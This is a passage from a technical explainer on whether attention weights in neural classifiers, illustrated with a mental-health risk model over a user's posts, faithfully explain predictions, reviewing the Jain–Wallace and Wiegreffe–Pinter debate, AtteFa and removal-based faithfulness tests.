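Pathology has the same problem. To classify a tissue slide, developers cut the image into hundreds or thousands of patches and train a model with one label for the whole slide, much as a risk model has one label for all of a user's posts. Researchers call this setup multiple instance learning (MIL). In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) note that the final network in the standard attention version is non-linear, so two patches with moderate weights may together decide the outcome, and that a patch may have a high weight because it is evidence against a diagnosis, as with benign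 tissue that looks like cancer.

Javed and colleagues apply the final network to each weighted patch separately and add up the results, which gives every patch an exact, signed contribution. The accuracy was similar to or better than the standard version's. They describe these contributions as each patch's true marginal effect on the prediction, which can only be right if the other patches keep their weights. With softmax attention, deleting a patch changes all the other weights, so its contribution still differs from its leave-one-out effect, as it does for the five posts.

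### Several attention heads

Many models calculate several sets of attention weights in parallel, one for each "head". Each head also transforms the post vectors in its own way, into "value vectors", before averaging them. A post therefore has a separate weight and post score in each head. If the layers after the heads are linear, the post's contribution can still be calculated exactly, but a developer who wants to display one weight per post has to combine its weights from all the heads.

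Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a one-layer model of this kind mathematically. They point out that the two usual ways of combining weights across heads, taking the average or the maximum, can lead to very different explanations. Suppose a model has two heads, and one post has a weight of 0.45 in both, while another has 0.50 in the first and 0.10 in the second. The average ranks the first post higher (0.45 against 0.30), but the maximum ranks the second higher (0.50 against 0.45).

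Averaging across heads can also give a post's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose the model averages the outputs of two heads, and the second post has a weight of 0.5 and a post score of +1 in the first head, and a weight of 0.1 and a post score of −3 in the second. Its true contribution is $(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3))/2$, or +0.10. Multiplying its average weight by its average post score gives $0.3 \times (-1)$, or −0.30.

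A large weight may even have no effect. Lopardo and colleagues show that if the final layer maps an item's value vector to zero, the item has no influence, whatever its weight. Nearly the same thing happens in large language models. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), they can give a large weight to the first token of a text, whose value vector is so small that almost no information passes on. A risk model built on a language model that reads the whole posting history could do the same, and a display of its weights might then highlight the start of the history for every user.

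### How a contextual encoder moves information between posts

A contextual encoder makes the attention weights harder to interpret than the other complications do, because it mixes information across posts before the weights are applied. The weight on one post therefore applies to a vector that also contains information from other posts.

One common contextual encoder is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the posts in order and carries a memory from each post to the next. In a much simplified version, each post's new vector is half its own content and half the previous post's new vector, and the first post keeps its own vector. The new vector for D then consists of 50 percent D, 25 percent C and 12.5 percent each of A and B. Its post score is

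$$0.5(-0.5) + 0.25(3) + 0.125(-2) + 0.125(1) = +0.375$$

Post D had a post score of −0.5 on its own. Its position now has a positive score because it carries part of the post on hopelessness. Even an exact calculation of contributions would show "post D" raising the risk score, although its own text, about the therapy session, still lowers it.

If the attention weights stay as they were, the share of the user's vector that comes from each post's text is:

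| Post | Attention weight | Share from the post's own text |
|---|---|---|
| A (poor sleep) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B (football) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C (hopelessness) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D (therapy session) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| E (irritability) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The text of post A now counts as much as the text of post D, even though A has only a quarter of the attention weight. A display of the weights would not show this.

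These shares are easy to calculate only because the example uses fixed halves. In a real LSTM, the text affects how much of each entry in the memory vector is kept at each step, and the steps are non-linear. The attention weights would also change, since the scoring layer calculates them from the mixed vectors.

A transformer mixes posts through self-attention, in which each post's new vector is a weighted average over all the posts. If D's new vector is 60 percent its own content and 10 percent content from each of the other four posts, its post score is $0.6(-0.5) + 0.1(1 - 2 + 3 + 2)$, or +0.1, so even this fairly mild mixing changes the sign. Unless the developer blocks it, the mixing runs both forward and backward in time, so D's vector may include part of E, a later post. A clinician who relied on D's date would then be looking at the wrong point in the user's history.

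The leave-one-out formula no longer works in these models. Deleting post C changes the vector for D, which changes D's logit and weight, so the only way to find the effect is to run the model again.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, where the items are tokens instead of posts, and found that each position's vector mixes in a great deal of context. A token's own share of its vector shrinks from layer to layer, although it usually remains the largest single share, and most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. On this evidence, a weight on a position is still some guide to the token there, but it also reflects other tokens. The amount of mixing may be higher or lower for posts.

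Brunner and colleagues also prove that when a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in the BERT model they studied), infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. In the simplest case, two posts have identical vectors, and moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output. A contextual encoder can make vectors more alike because it mixes the same material into many of them.

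The risk model of Zhang and colleagues passes posts through a contextual encoder before weighting them. The weight of 0.202 in their printed example therefore applied to the encoder's output for that post, which reflects more than the text they printed.

### How often the top item counts against the prediction

The formulas show that a heavily weighted item can lower a prediction, but not how often this happens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each input, they removed the word or image region with the largest explanation weight and checked whether the probability of the predicted class fell. Because attention weights are always positive, they counted a rise in probability as a violation. They averaged over three removal methods so that the results would depend less on how the item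 was removed.

They covered six tasks, including sentiment analysis and questions about images. Their models were mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top, plus two transformers that answer questions about images. The average violation rates were:

| Explanation | General attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
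| Attention times gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the general attention models, the item with the most attention counted against the prediction almost a third of the time. That is better than random, so the weights contained some information about whether an item counted for or against the prediction, although in the transformers they contained almost none.

The third method multiplies each weight by the gradient, which measures how the output would change if that weight grew. With a linear final layer, the gradient of the total with respect to a post's weight is that post's score, so the product is the post's contribution to the total. This probably explains why the method did well in the simpler models. On Yelp reviews, adding just the sign of the gradient to the attention weights cut violations from 31 to 16 percent, and using the full gradient cut them to 2 percent.

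Liu and colleagues tested the transformers only on images paired with questions, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from the task. But when they added layers to the simpler models on two sentiment datasets, violations became more common for almost every method, which suggests depth matters too. They also acknowledge that removing part of an input may disturb a model in ways unrelated to that part's importance.

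The models are now old, but more recent work in pathology has found similar problems. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods in 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two encoders and three model designs. They ranked each slide's patches by each method, removed them in that order and in reverse, and measured how much the change in the prediction differed between the two orders. Attention was almost always much less faithful than the three best methods, and overall its faithfulness was closer to that of a random ranking than to theirs. It did somewhat better in classification than in the other tasks. One of the three best methods runs the model on each patch alone, which is the counterpart of a post score.

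Part of attention's deficit probably comes from the weights' lack of a sign. A ranking by attention puts strong evidence for and against a prediction together at the top, so removing the top patches pushes the output in both directions. Consistent with this, *CAR-MIL* (2026) found that a standard attention model's confidence did not fall steadily as items were removed in order of attention. High weights can also fall on items the model doesn't need. In *GCE-MIL* (2026), removing the patches with the most attention changed the average F1 by only 0.033 (on a scale from 0 to 1). None of these studies tested a model of social media posts, so the rates may not carry over, but the weights will still lack a sign because softmax makes them all positive.

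### A checklist for reading a model description

The methods section of a paper usually answers most of these questions.

1. Does the encoder process each post alone? A transformer such as BERT may mix the words inside a post without causing this problem. If an LSTM or transformer runs over the sequence of posts, the weights apply to mixtures of posts.
2. How many sets of attention weights are there? With several heads or layers, the displayed weight depends on how the developer combined them.
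3. What comes after the average? A single layer with one output node and a sigmoid allows exact contributions. A hidden layer with an activation function usually does not.
4. Does anything else reach the final layer? Han and colleagues' model also takes metaphors as input, so the weights on tweets cover only part of what it uses.
5. Does a filter choose the posts first? If so, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, another post may take the place of a removed one, and the leave-one-out formula would give the wrong answer.
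6. Does the display show weights or signed contributions? *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) compares designs that make a separate prediction for each item before combining them, which gives class-specific values, with ordinary attention, which gives only general importance.

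## Testing whether different weights would give the same prediction

When a model has a contextual encoder or a non-linear final layer, researchers can't work out a post's effect from its attention weight and post score alone, so they have to experiment on the trained model. In the best-known experiments, they keep the text the same and change the weights. If very different weights give the same risk score, it is less clear why the original weights should count as the reason for that score.

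### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out two conditions that they would expect faithful weights to meet:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each part of the input matters.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights are as good an explanation as the original ones.

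They tested both conditions on models that weight the words in a text, not a user's posts, but these models have the familiar design of an encoder, softmax weights, an average and a final layer. Neither held reliably, and they concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

Jain and Wallace open with a scathing movie review that a model scored 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The word "waste" had a large weight, which looks like a sensible reason for the score. But they found another set of weights that favored the word "was" and also gave 0.01. A reader who saw only the second set would draw a very different conclusion about the model.

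### Agreement with other measures

For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures. One was the leave-one-out effect of each word. The other was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly while the weights stayed fixed. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

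$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the example with five posts, the order is D, C, E, A, B by attention weight and D, C, E, B, A by the size of the leave-one-out effect on the total. Only A and B change places, so nine of the ten pairs are in the same order in both rankings and τ is 0.8.

Jain and Wallace used two main encoders. The first was a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from the whole text. The second was an "averaging" encoder that transforms each word separately. Some of their average values of τ were as follows, with a range where the two classes differed:

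| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from movie reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole movie reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

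A τ of 0.4 means that about 70 percent of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.08 means about 54 percent, when guessing would give 50. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained some information about importance, but not much. The averaging encoder's weights agreed with the gradients far better on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement because it mixes information across words before the model calculates the weights. A contextual encoder in a risk model does the same across posts.

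These numbers should be read with caution because most words in a 2,000-word discharge summary are irrelevant, and their arbitrary order affects τ as much as the order of the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and also that the weights might agree with the other measures on the top few words. But this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which still agreed with each other better than the BiLSTM's weights agreed with either, usually by more than 0.2.

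A deeper objection is that nobody knows whether the comparison measures are faithful. In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe a later study that found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods and concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion at all. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, also hold that a correlation with such measures, or the lack of one, is not evidence for or against faithfulness.

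This seems too strong for leave-one-out effects. They measure how the model's output changes when a word is removed, which is close to what a clinician asks when they ask whether a post changed the score. Still, a low τ does not prove the weights wrong, since even in the simplest design a post's effect depends on its post score as well as its weight. A high τ would not prove them right either, because Jain and Wallace compared the weights with the size of each effect and ignored its direction. Liu and colleagues later criticised this gap in faithfulness tests generally. In the five-post example, τ is 0.8 even though the post with the largest weight lowers the risk score.

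### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace first kept each text's word vectors fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output hardly changed, even when a single word had originally held a large share of the weight.

They then searched for adversarial attention: weights as different as possible from the model's own that kept the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). To measure how different two sets of weights $a$ and $b$ are, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

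$$\text{JSD}(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i \ln\frac{b_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{a_i+b_i}{2}$$

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when no item has a nonzero weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to this maximum.

The five posts show how this can happen. Their post scores are +1, −2, +3, −0.5 and +2, and the model's own weights give a total of 0.95. Two other sets of weights give the same total:

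$$0.41 \times (-2) + 0.59 \times 3 = 0.95 \qquad \text{(posts B and C)}$$

$$0.42 \times (-0.5) + 0.58 \times 2 = 0.95 \qquad \text{(posts D and E)}$$

The two sets have no post in common, so the JSD between them is at its maximum. One display would attribute the risk score of 0.72 to posts about football and hopelessness, and the other to posts about a therapy session and irritability.

Different weights that give the same prediction are easy to find. For a user with five posts, the weights have to sum to 1 and produce a total of 0.95, which makes two equations for five unknowns. A user with 362 posts has 362 unknowns and still only two equations. As long as some posts score above the total and others below it, there will be many solutions. These adversarial weights therefore exist largely because of arithmetic, and we learn little from them about how the model reached its score.

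Shuffling is more informative because nobody chooses the new weights to reproduce the original prediction. In the example, swapping the weights of B and C changes the total from 0.95 to −0.05 and the risk score from 0.72 to 0.49. If shuffling barely changes a real model's predictions, the vectors the model averages must be nearly interchangeable as inputs to the final layer.

The one clear exception was the Diabetes task, in which the model judged whether a discharge summary had the billing code for diabetes. For summaries that the model classed as positive, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the search could not find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think a few words are nearly decisive in these summaries, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. For negative summaries, the weights could change freely without affecting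 the prediction, presumably because no particular word shows that a patient does not have diabetes. If risk models behave similarly, the weights may be more trustworthy for a user with one explicit post about suicide than for a user with hundreds of slightly gloomy posts.

### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the tests that used shuffled and adversarial weights.

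Their first argument was that a model's weights can't take just any value, because the attention component calculates them from the word vectors and is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and set new weights by hand, separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. A scoring layer that gave 0.41 to the football post, 0.59 to the hopelessness post and nothing to the rest would also have to give workable weights for every other user, and perhaps no such layer exists.

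The other objection is that a second explanation does not make the first one false. People use attention weights as "an explanation; not the explanation", in Wiegreffe and Pinter's words.

The strength of this second objection depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer who only wants a plausible account of why a text might deserve its label can accept several accounts at once. A clinician who asks whether post C raised the score is asking about one particular calculation. In the simplest design, that question has a definite answer because the model used its own weights, and the contribution of +0.75 is exact even if other weights would also have given 0.95. Jain and Wallace's second condition is therefore too demanding for that design. A contextual encoder's model also uses definite weights, but it applies them to vectors that mix information from different posts, so knowing the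 weights doesn't reveal which post's text mattered.

### Four other tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, which they ran on six of the same classification datasets with LSTM models.

**Equal weights.** They trained each model again with every weight fixed at an even share. If the model does as well without learned weights, the learned weights cannot be very important to it. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

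| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets at the bottom as not useful test cases, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of the evidence against attention, including 20 Newsgroups, which had the lowest correlations in the earlier study. But by the same reasoning, a developer who displays a risk model's attention weights without having compared the model to one with equal weights has not shown that the weights are useful.

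Training starts from random values, so two runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models even on the same data. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seed and measured how far their attention weights diverged. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely on negative Diabetes summaries, which makes the adversarial weights for those summaries less remarkable. Wiegreffe and Pinter use this variation as a baseline for judging adversarial weights. For a clinician, the variation would be a problem in itself, because two equally accurate copies of a risk model could highlight different posts by the same user.

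The third test took the weights from the trained LSTM model and fixed them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. The rest of the simpler model was then trained and its performance measured. If the LSTM's weights pick out useful words, they should help a model that has no access to context.

**A trained adversary.** The fourth test addresses their own first objection. They trained a second model with the same architecture to imitate the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first model's, instead of setting the weights by hand. A setting, λ, controls how strongly training rewards this difference in weights. The second model has to use one set of parameters for every text, so its attention weights are ones a real model can produce.

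On IMDB, one such adversary reached an F1 of 0.906 with an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights, more than half the possible distance, and its predictions hardly differed from the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that results like this support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also found that, for a given distance between the weights, a trained adversary's predictions differed more from the original model's than the earlier experiment with hand-set weights had suggested, so that experiment had considerably exaggerated the problem.

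They then used the adversary's weights to guide the simpler model. The F1 scores for all the guides were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler model's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

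The original LSTM weights were better guides than equal weights on all four datasets, and better than weights the simpler model learned itself. This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. On Diabetes, the adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original ones (0.503 against 0.753), and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights.

On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights scored slightly higher than the original ones (0.932 versus 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that these summaries contain a few telling words that are hard for an adversary to avoid, and that its weights stayed closer to the original there. But they were only slightly closer, with an average JSD of about 0.58 on Anemia and above 0.61 on the other datasets, out of a maximum of 0.69. Weights that are this far from the original and just as useful look very much like the equally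 good alternative that Jain and Wallace described.

The Diabetes result is also weaker than it looks, because the adversary that supplied those weights had an F1 of only 0.690, compared with the original model's 0.775. The IMDB result is cleaner, because the adversary kept an F1 of 0.905, but the simpler model's F1 fell to 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

Even so, the guiding test shows that the heavily weighted words are useful by themselves, not that the LSTM model relied on them, so it does not measure faithfulness. The adversary may also have done poorly because its encoder moved the useful information to other positions in the text and its weights shifted to those positions. In that case, the weights would correctly show where the adversary kept its information, but a model that reads each word alone would get nothing useful from the words there.

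### Why the weights can move so freely

A later study, *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), helps to explain these results. Tutek and Šnajder calculated what the model would predict if all the weight were on a single word's vector, which is the equivalent of a post score. In an ordinary LSTM model, most words in their example gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text, including words with no bearing on the task. The encoder had spread the information behind the prediction across the word vectors, so it made little difference which words got the weight.

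Suppose an encoder mixed the five posts until every post's score was close to 0.95. Any attention weights would then give a total close to 0.95, so shuffling them would barely change the prediction. A display that highlighted the football post would be no less accurate or useful than one that highlighted the post about hopelessness.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to prevent this by adding a penalty during training that kept each word's vector close to the word's original embedding. On IMDB, shuffling the weights lowered F1 (out of 100) by 13.4 points in an ordinary model and by 43.3 in a model trained with the penalty, so the second model's predictions evidently depended more on the weights. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. Adding layers to an ordinary LSTM had the opposite effect, and with three layers, shuffling lowered F1 by only 1.4 points. Tutek and Šnajder consider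 their remedy a step forward but "by no means" foolproof, and their results with deeper networks are preliminary.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reported results more favorable to attention. They tested whether the positions with the highest weights are also the ones whose vectors are most informative about the model's output. They grouped the vectors across the test data by weight rank and estimated each group's mutual information with the output, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. For a BiLSTM with the kind of attention most risk models use, the ranking by weight agreed closely with the ranking by mutual information, with an average weighted τ of 0.92. With scaled dot-product attention, a different way of calculating the weights, the average over all encoders was only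 0.45. The weights were also less reliable when they were close together.

Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on trained adversaries, and τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. An adversary's weights still pointed to the positions that held the most information about its output, even though those positions were different. This fits the idea that the information and the weights change together. But the study did not trace the vectors back to the original words. Its τ also describes averages over a whole test set, so a high value does not show that the top post for one particular user was the most informative.

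### What each side conceded

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out effects are not a ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. They accepted that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under a model's own attention component, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They also limited their firm conclusions to recurrent encoders such as the BiLSTM.

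Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks even when a real model has to produce them. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. They defended attention by arguing that earlier work had not ruled it out as an explanation, and that whether it counts as one depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. That is a much weaker claim than Han and colleagues' claim that the weights in their depression model quantify how much each tweet contributes to the predicted label.

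### AtteFa

The trained adversary requires choosing λ, and the results depend on that choice. In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) removed the choice and turned the test into a single number, AtteFa, which they later applied to models of users' posts. The calculation has three steps.

1. Train the original model in the usual way.
2. Train an adversary with the same architecture. For each text, let $d$ be the absolute difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, and divide the JSD between their weights by its maximum, 0.693, so that both quantities run from 0 to 1. Training minimises

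$$d - \frac{\text{JSD}}{0.693}$$

3. Average both quantities over the test data and divide one by the other, with a cap at 1:

$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{d}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\ 1\right)$$

Amini and Kosseim report the total variation distance (TVD), which is half of $d$, and divide it by its maximum of 0.5, which gives $d$ again. If an adversary's risk scores differed from the original scores by 0.02 on average and its weights fell on entirely different posts, AtteFa would be 0.02. If the scores differed by 0.30 and the weights by half the maximum distance, AtteFa would be 0.60. A low value means that the weights can change a lot without much effect on the predictions.

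To check that the measure behaves sensibly, Amini and Kosseim made up texts of 50 to 100 words. Some of the words expressed a positive or negative sentiment that matched the text's label, and all the others were the word "something". They compared an LSTM with a non-contextual encoder, which processes each word alone. The averages over nine runs were:

| Informative words per text | AtteFa, non-contextual encoder | AtteFa, LSTM |
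|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 25% of words | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 50% of words | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 75% of words | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| All words | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The contrast between the encoders is most striking in the first row. Only one word in each text is informative about the label, so the weight should clearly go to that word. The adversary could move the weight elsewhere and keep the predictions with the LSTM, but not with the non-contextual encoder. The LSTM can copy the information to the position of an uninformative "something", and the attention component can then put its weight there. Amini and Kosseim give the example of "football is life", where an LSTM could store at the position of "is" the information that the text is about sport. Similarly, a risk model's display could highlight a post about football because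 the encoder has stored information from a post about hopelessness at that position.

Amini and Kosseim also conclude that weights become less faithful as informative words become more common, because attention can then shift among those words. This is plausible and matters for users who express the same symptom in dozens of posts, but the detailed results suggest caution about the numbers.

In every run with one to ten informative words, the non-contextual adversary had an F1 of either 0 or 0.662. These are about the values a model gets on balanced data if it puts every text in the same class. The adversaries were not imitating the original model at all. A model that gives every text the same score will differ from a confident model by about 0.5 on average when the classes are balanced, so AtteFa comes out at about 0.5 when the weights have moved as far as they can. The value of 0.82 for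 one informative word is higher only because the weights moved less far:

$$\frac{0.231/0.5}{0.393/0.693} \approx 0.82$$

With two informative words, the TVD was about the same (0.246 instead of 0.231), but the JSD rose to 0.670. On balanced data, a value of 0.5 may therefore already mean that the adversary failed completely, so reading it as "half faithful" would be a mistake.

The average of 0.27 for texts with 25 percent informative words is also misleading, because five of the nine runs gave values near 0.5 and the other four gave values below 0.005. In those four, the adversary had almost perfect accuracy and very different weights, so the other five runs must have missed such adversaries. A high AtteFa can mean either that no good adversary exists or that training did not find one, and a single run cannot show which.

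A low value is more robust than a high one, because it comes with an actual model that has different weights and similar predictions. The contrast between encoders also appeared in the six real datasets, where the averages were 0.19 to 0.44 for the non-contextual encoder and 0.01 to 0.12 for the LSTM. (Amini and Kosseim's results show that predictions moved more with the non-contextual encoder, although they write at one point that predictions moved less.) They limit the measure to binary classification with a single attention head. With several heads, an adversary could swap them and appear to have new weights without any real change.

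### Whether a second model can show anything about the first

The main objection to AtteFa is that it may not measure faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model trained to have unusual weights is no longer the model anyone wanted to explain. They think Wiegreffe and Pinter could use a trained adversary to criticise hand-set weights, but that nobody can use one to measure how faithful the original weights are.

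Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation should not vary when the input and output stay the same. A test with a trained adversary assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way.

The second assumption is doubtful for risk models. Suppose that users who write about poor sleep nearly always write about hopelessness too. One model might rely on the sleep posts and another on the hopelessness posts, yet their risk scores could be almost identical. AtteFa would then be close to 0, even if each model's weights were perfectly faithful to its own calculation.

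Tutek and Šnajder ran the adversary test for completeness but drew few conclusions from it, because without knowing which explanations are reasonable for a text, they could not tell a misleading set of weights from a legitimate alternative. They also suspected that an adversary trained to copy a model's mistakes tends to learn the same patterns in the data, which would make different weights seem harder to find than they are.

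It seems best to treat AtteFa as a measure of how tightly the predictions constrain the weights. A low value means that the same risk score could have come with quite different highlighted posts if training had gone another way. A clinician then has good reason not to use the highlighted posts to explain the score, but a low value does not prove that the model ignored them. A high value would make it less likely that the highlights are an accident of training, but it would not show whether a highlighted post raised or lowered the score.

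All these tests also assume that the developer trained the original model in good faith, since a developer can deliberately train a model to show misleading weights.

### Where the debate has moved

Later researchers have mostly stopped looking for a single answer. Madsen and colleagues tested attention by a different method and found that its faithfulness varied by task, from good on some datasets to poor on others. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which changing the weights seriously harmed performance in tasks that involve two texts, such as translation, but not in tasks with a single text, such as sentiment classification. A risk model reads a single sequence of posts, so it probably belongs with the single-text tasks, where the case for attention as an explanation is weaker. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side of the original exchange had a solid theoretical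 foundation.

Recent papers still use the arguments from 2019. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses a model that weights the sentences of a legal case, repeats the defence that attention offers one explanation among several. But it also checks how the predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence comes from encoder models that classify texts, and extends the tests to models that generate text.

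Researchers now mostly use direct interventions of this kind instead of searching for adversarial weights. *CVTA* (2026) tests a model that predicts measurements over time. One test sets the three largest attention weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and measures the change in error from the unaltered model. A separate test does the same with the three smallest weights. Removing the largest weights made the predictions substantially and consistently worse, which the paper presents as evidence that the weights are faithful. The rise in error is evidence that the model depends on what it attends to, but it does not show what each variable contributed.

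*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) used an intervention test to check the attention weights in a detector of fake speech. The weights passed in one setting (correlation 0.62) and failed in another (correlation −0.28, not statistically significant). Both settings used the same attention mechanism, and the pattern of weights was numerically stable in both, so a check for stability alone would not have shown that the weights were unreliable in the second setting.

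## Testing by removing posts

Experiments with shuffled or adversarial weights show how a model behaves with weights it would not normally use. To find out what a highlighted post did to the score, a researcher can leave the trained model alone and change the user's history instead:

1. Record the risk score for the full history and rank the posts by attention weight.
2. Remove the top post, or the top few, and run the model again. In a separate run, keep only those posts.
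3. Repeat step 2 several times with the same number of random posts.
4. Repeat it with the posts that another method ranks highest, such as those with the largest contributions.
5. Average the changes over many users and compare the rankings.

Removing any posts can change the score, so the test needs random removal as a baseline. If removing highly weighted posts changes the score more than removing random ones, that shows only that the weights contain some information. Comparing the weights with another method shows whether a better ranking was available.

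### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

Two of the most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full history $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted posts. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

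High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes less confident without the highlighted posts. Low sufficiency means that those posts alone give about the same confidence as the full history, or more. For a user whom the model flags as at risk, $p$ is simply the risk score. The five invented posts, with a risk score of 0.72, give these values:

| Highlighted posts | Risk score without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk score from them alone | Sufficiency |
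|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (hopelessness) | 0.57 | +0.15 | 0.95 | −0.23 |
| D (therapy session) | 0.87 | −0.15 | 0.38 | +0.34 |
| D and C (top two by attention weight) | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| C and E (top two by contribution) | 0.41 | +0.31 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Post D has the largest attention weight but does badly on both measures. The risk score rises when it is removed, and the model would not flag a user who had written only that post. Post C does well on both. Together, D and C give almost the same score as the full history, but removing both barely changes the score. Random pairs of these posts have an average comprehensiveness of 0.01, slightly higher than that of D and C, the two posts with the largest attention weights.

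By convention, lower sufficiency is always better. That is debatable here, since C alone gives a score of 0.95, and showing a clinician only C would suggest a higher risk than the model predicted from the whole history.

A decision-flip count is the number of posts a researcher has to remove, starting from the top of a ranking, before the predicted class changes. Removing posts in order of contribution clears the flag after two posts, C and E. In order of attention weight, the score is 0.87 after D is removed, 0.76 after C, and exactly 0.50 after E. It falls below the cut-off only after A is removed too, so the count is four. Flip counts are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on the starting score. A user at 0.51 could lose the flag after almost any removal, while a user at 0.98 may keep it through dozens.

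DeYoung and colleagues offered their measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

### The decision-flip experiments of 2019

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran removal tests on hierarchical attention networks, which Yang and colleagues had introduced. The models classified reviews by rating and Yahoo Answers questions by topic, with five or ten classes. Average document length ranged from 4 to 16 sentences across the datasets. To remove a sentence, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

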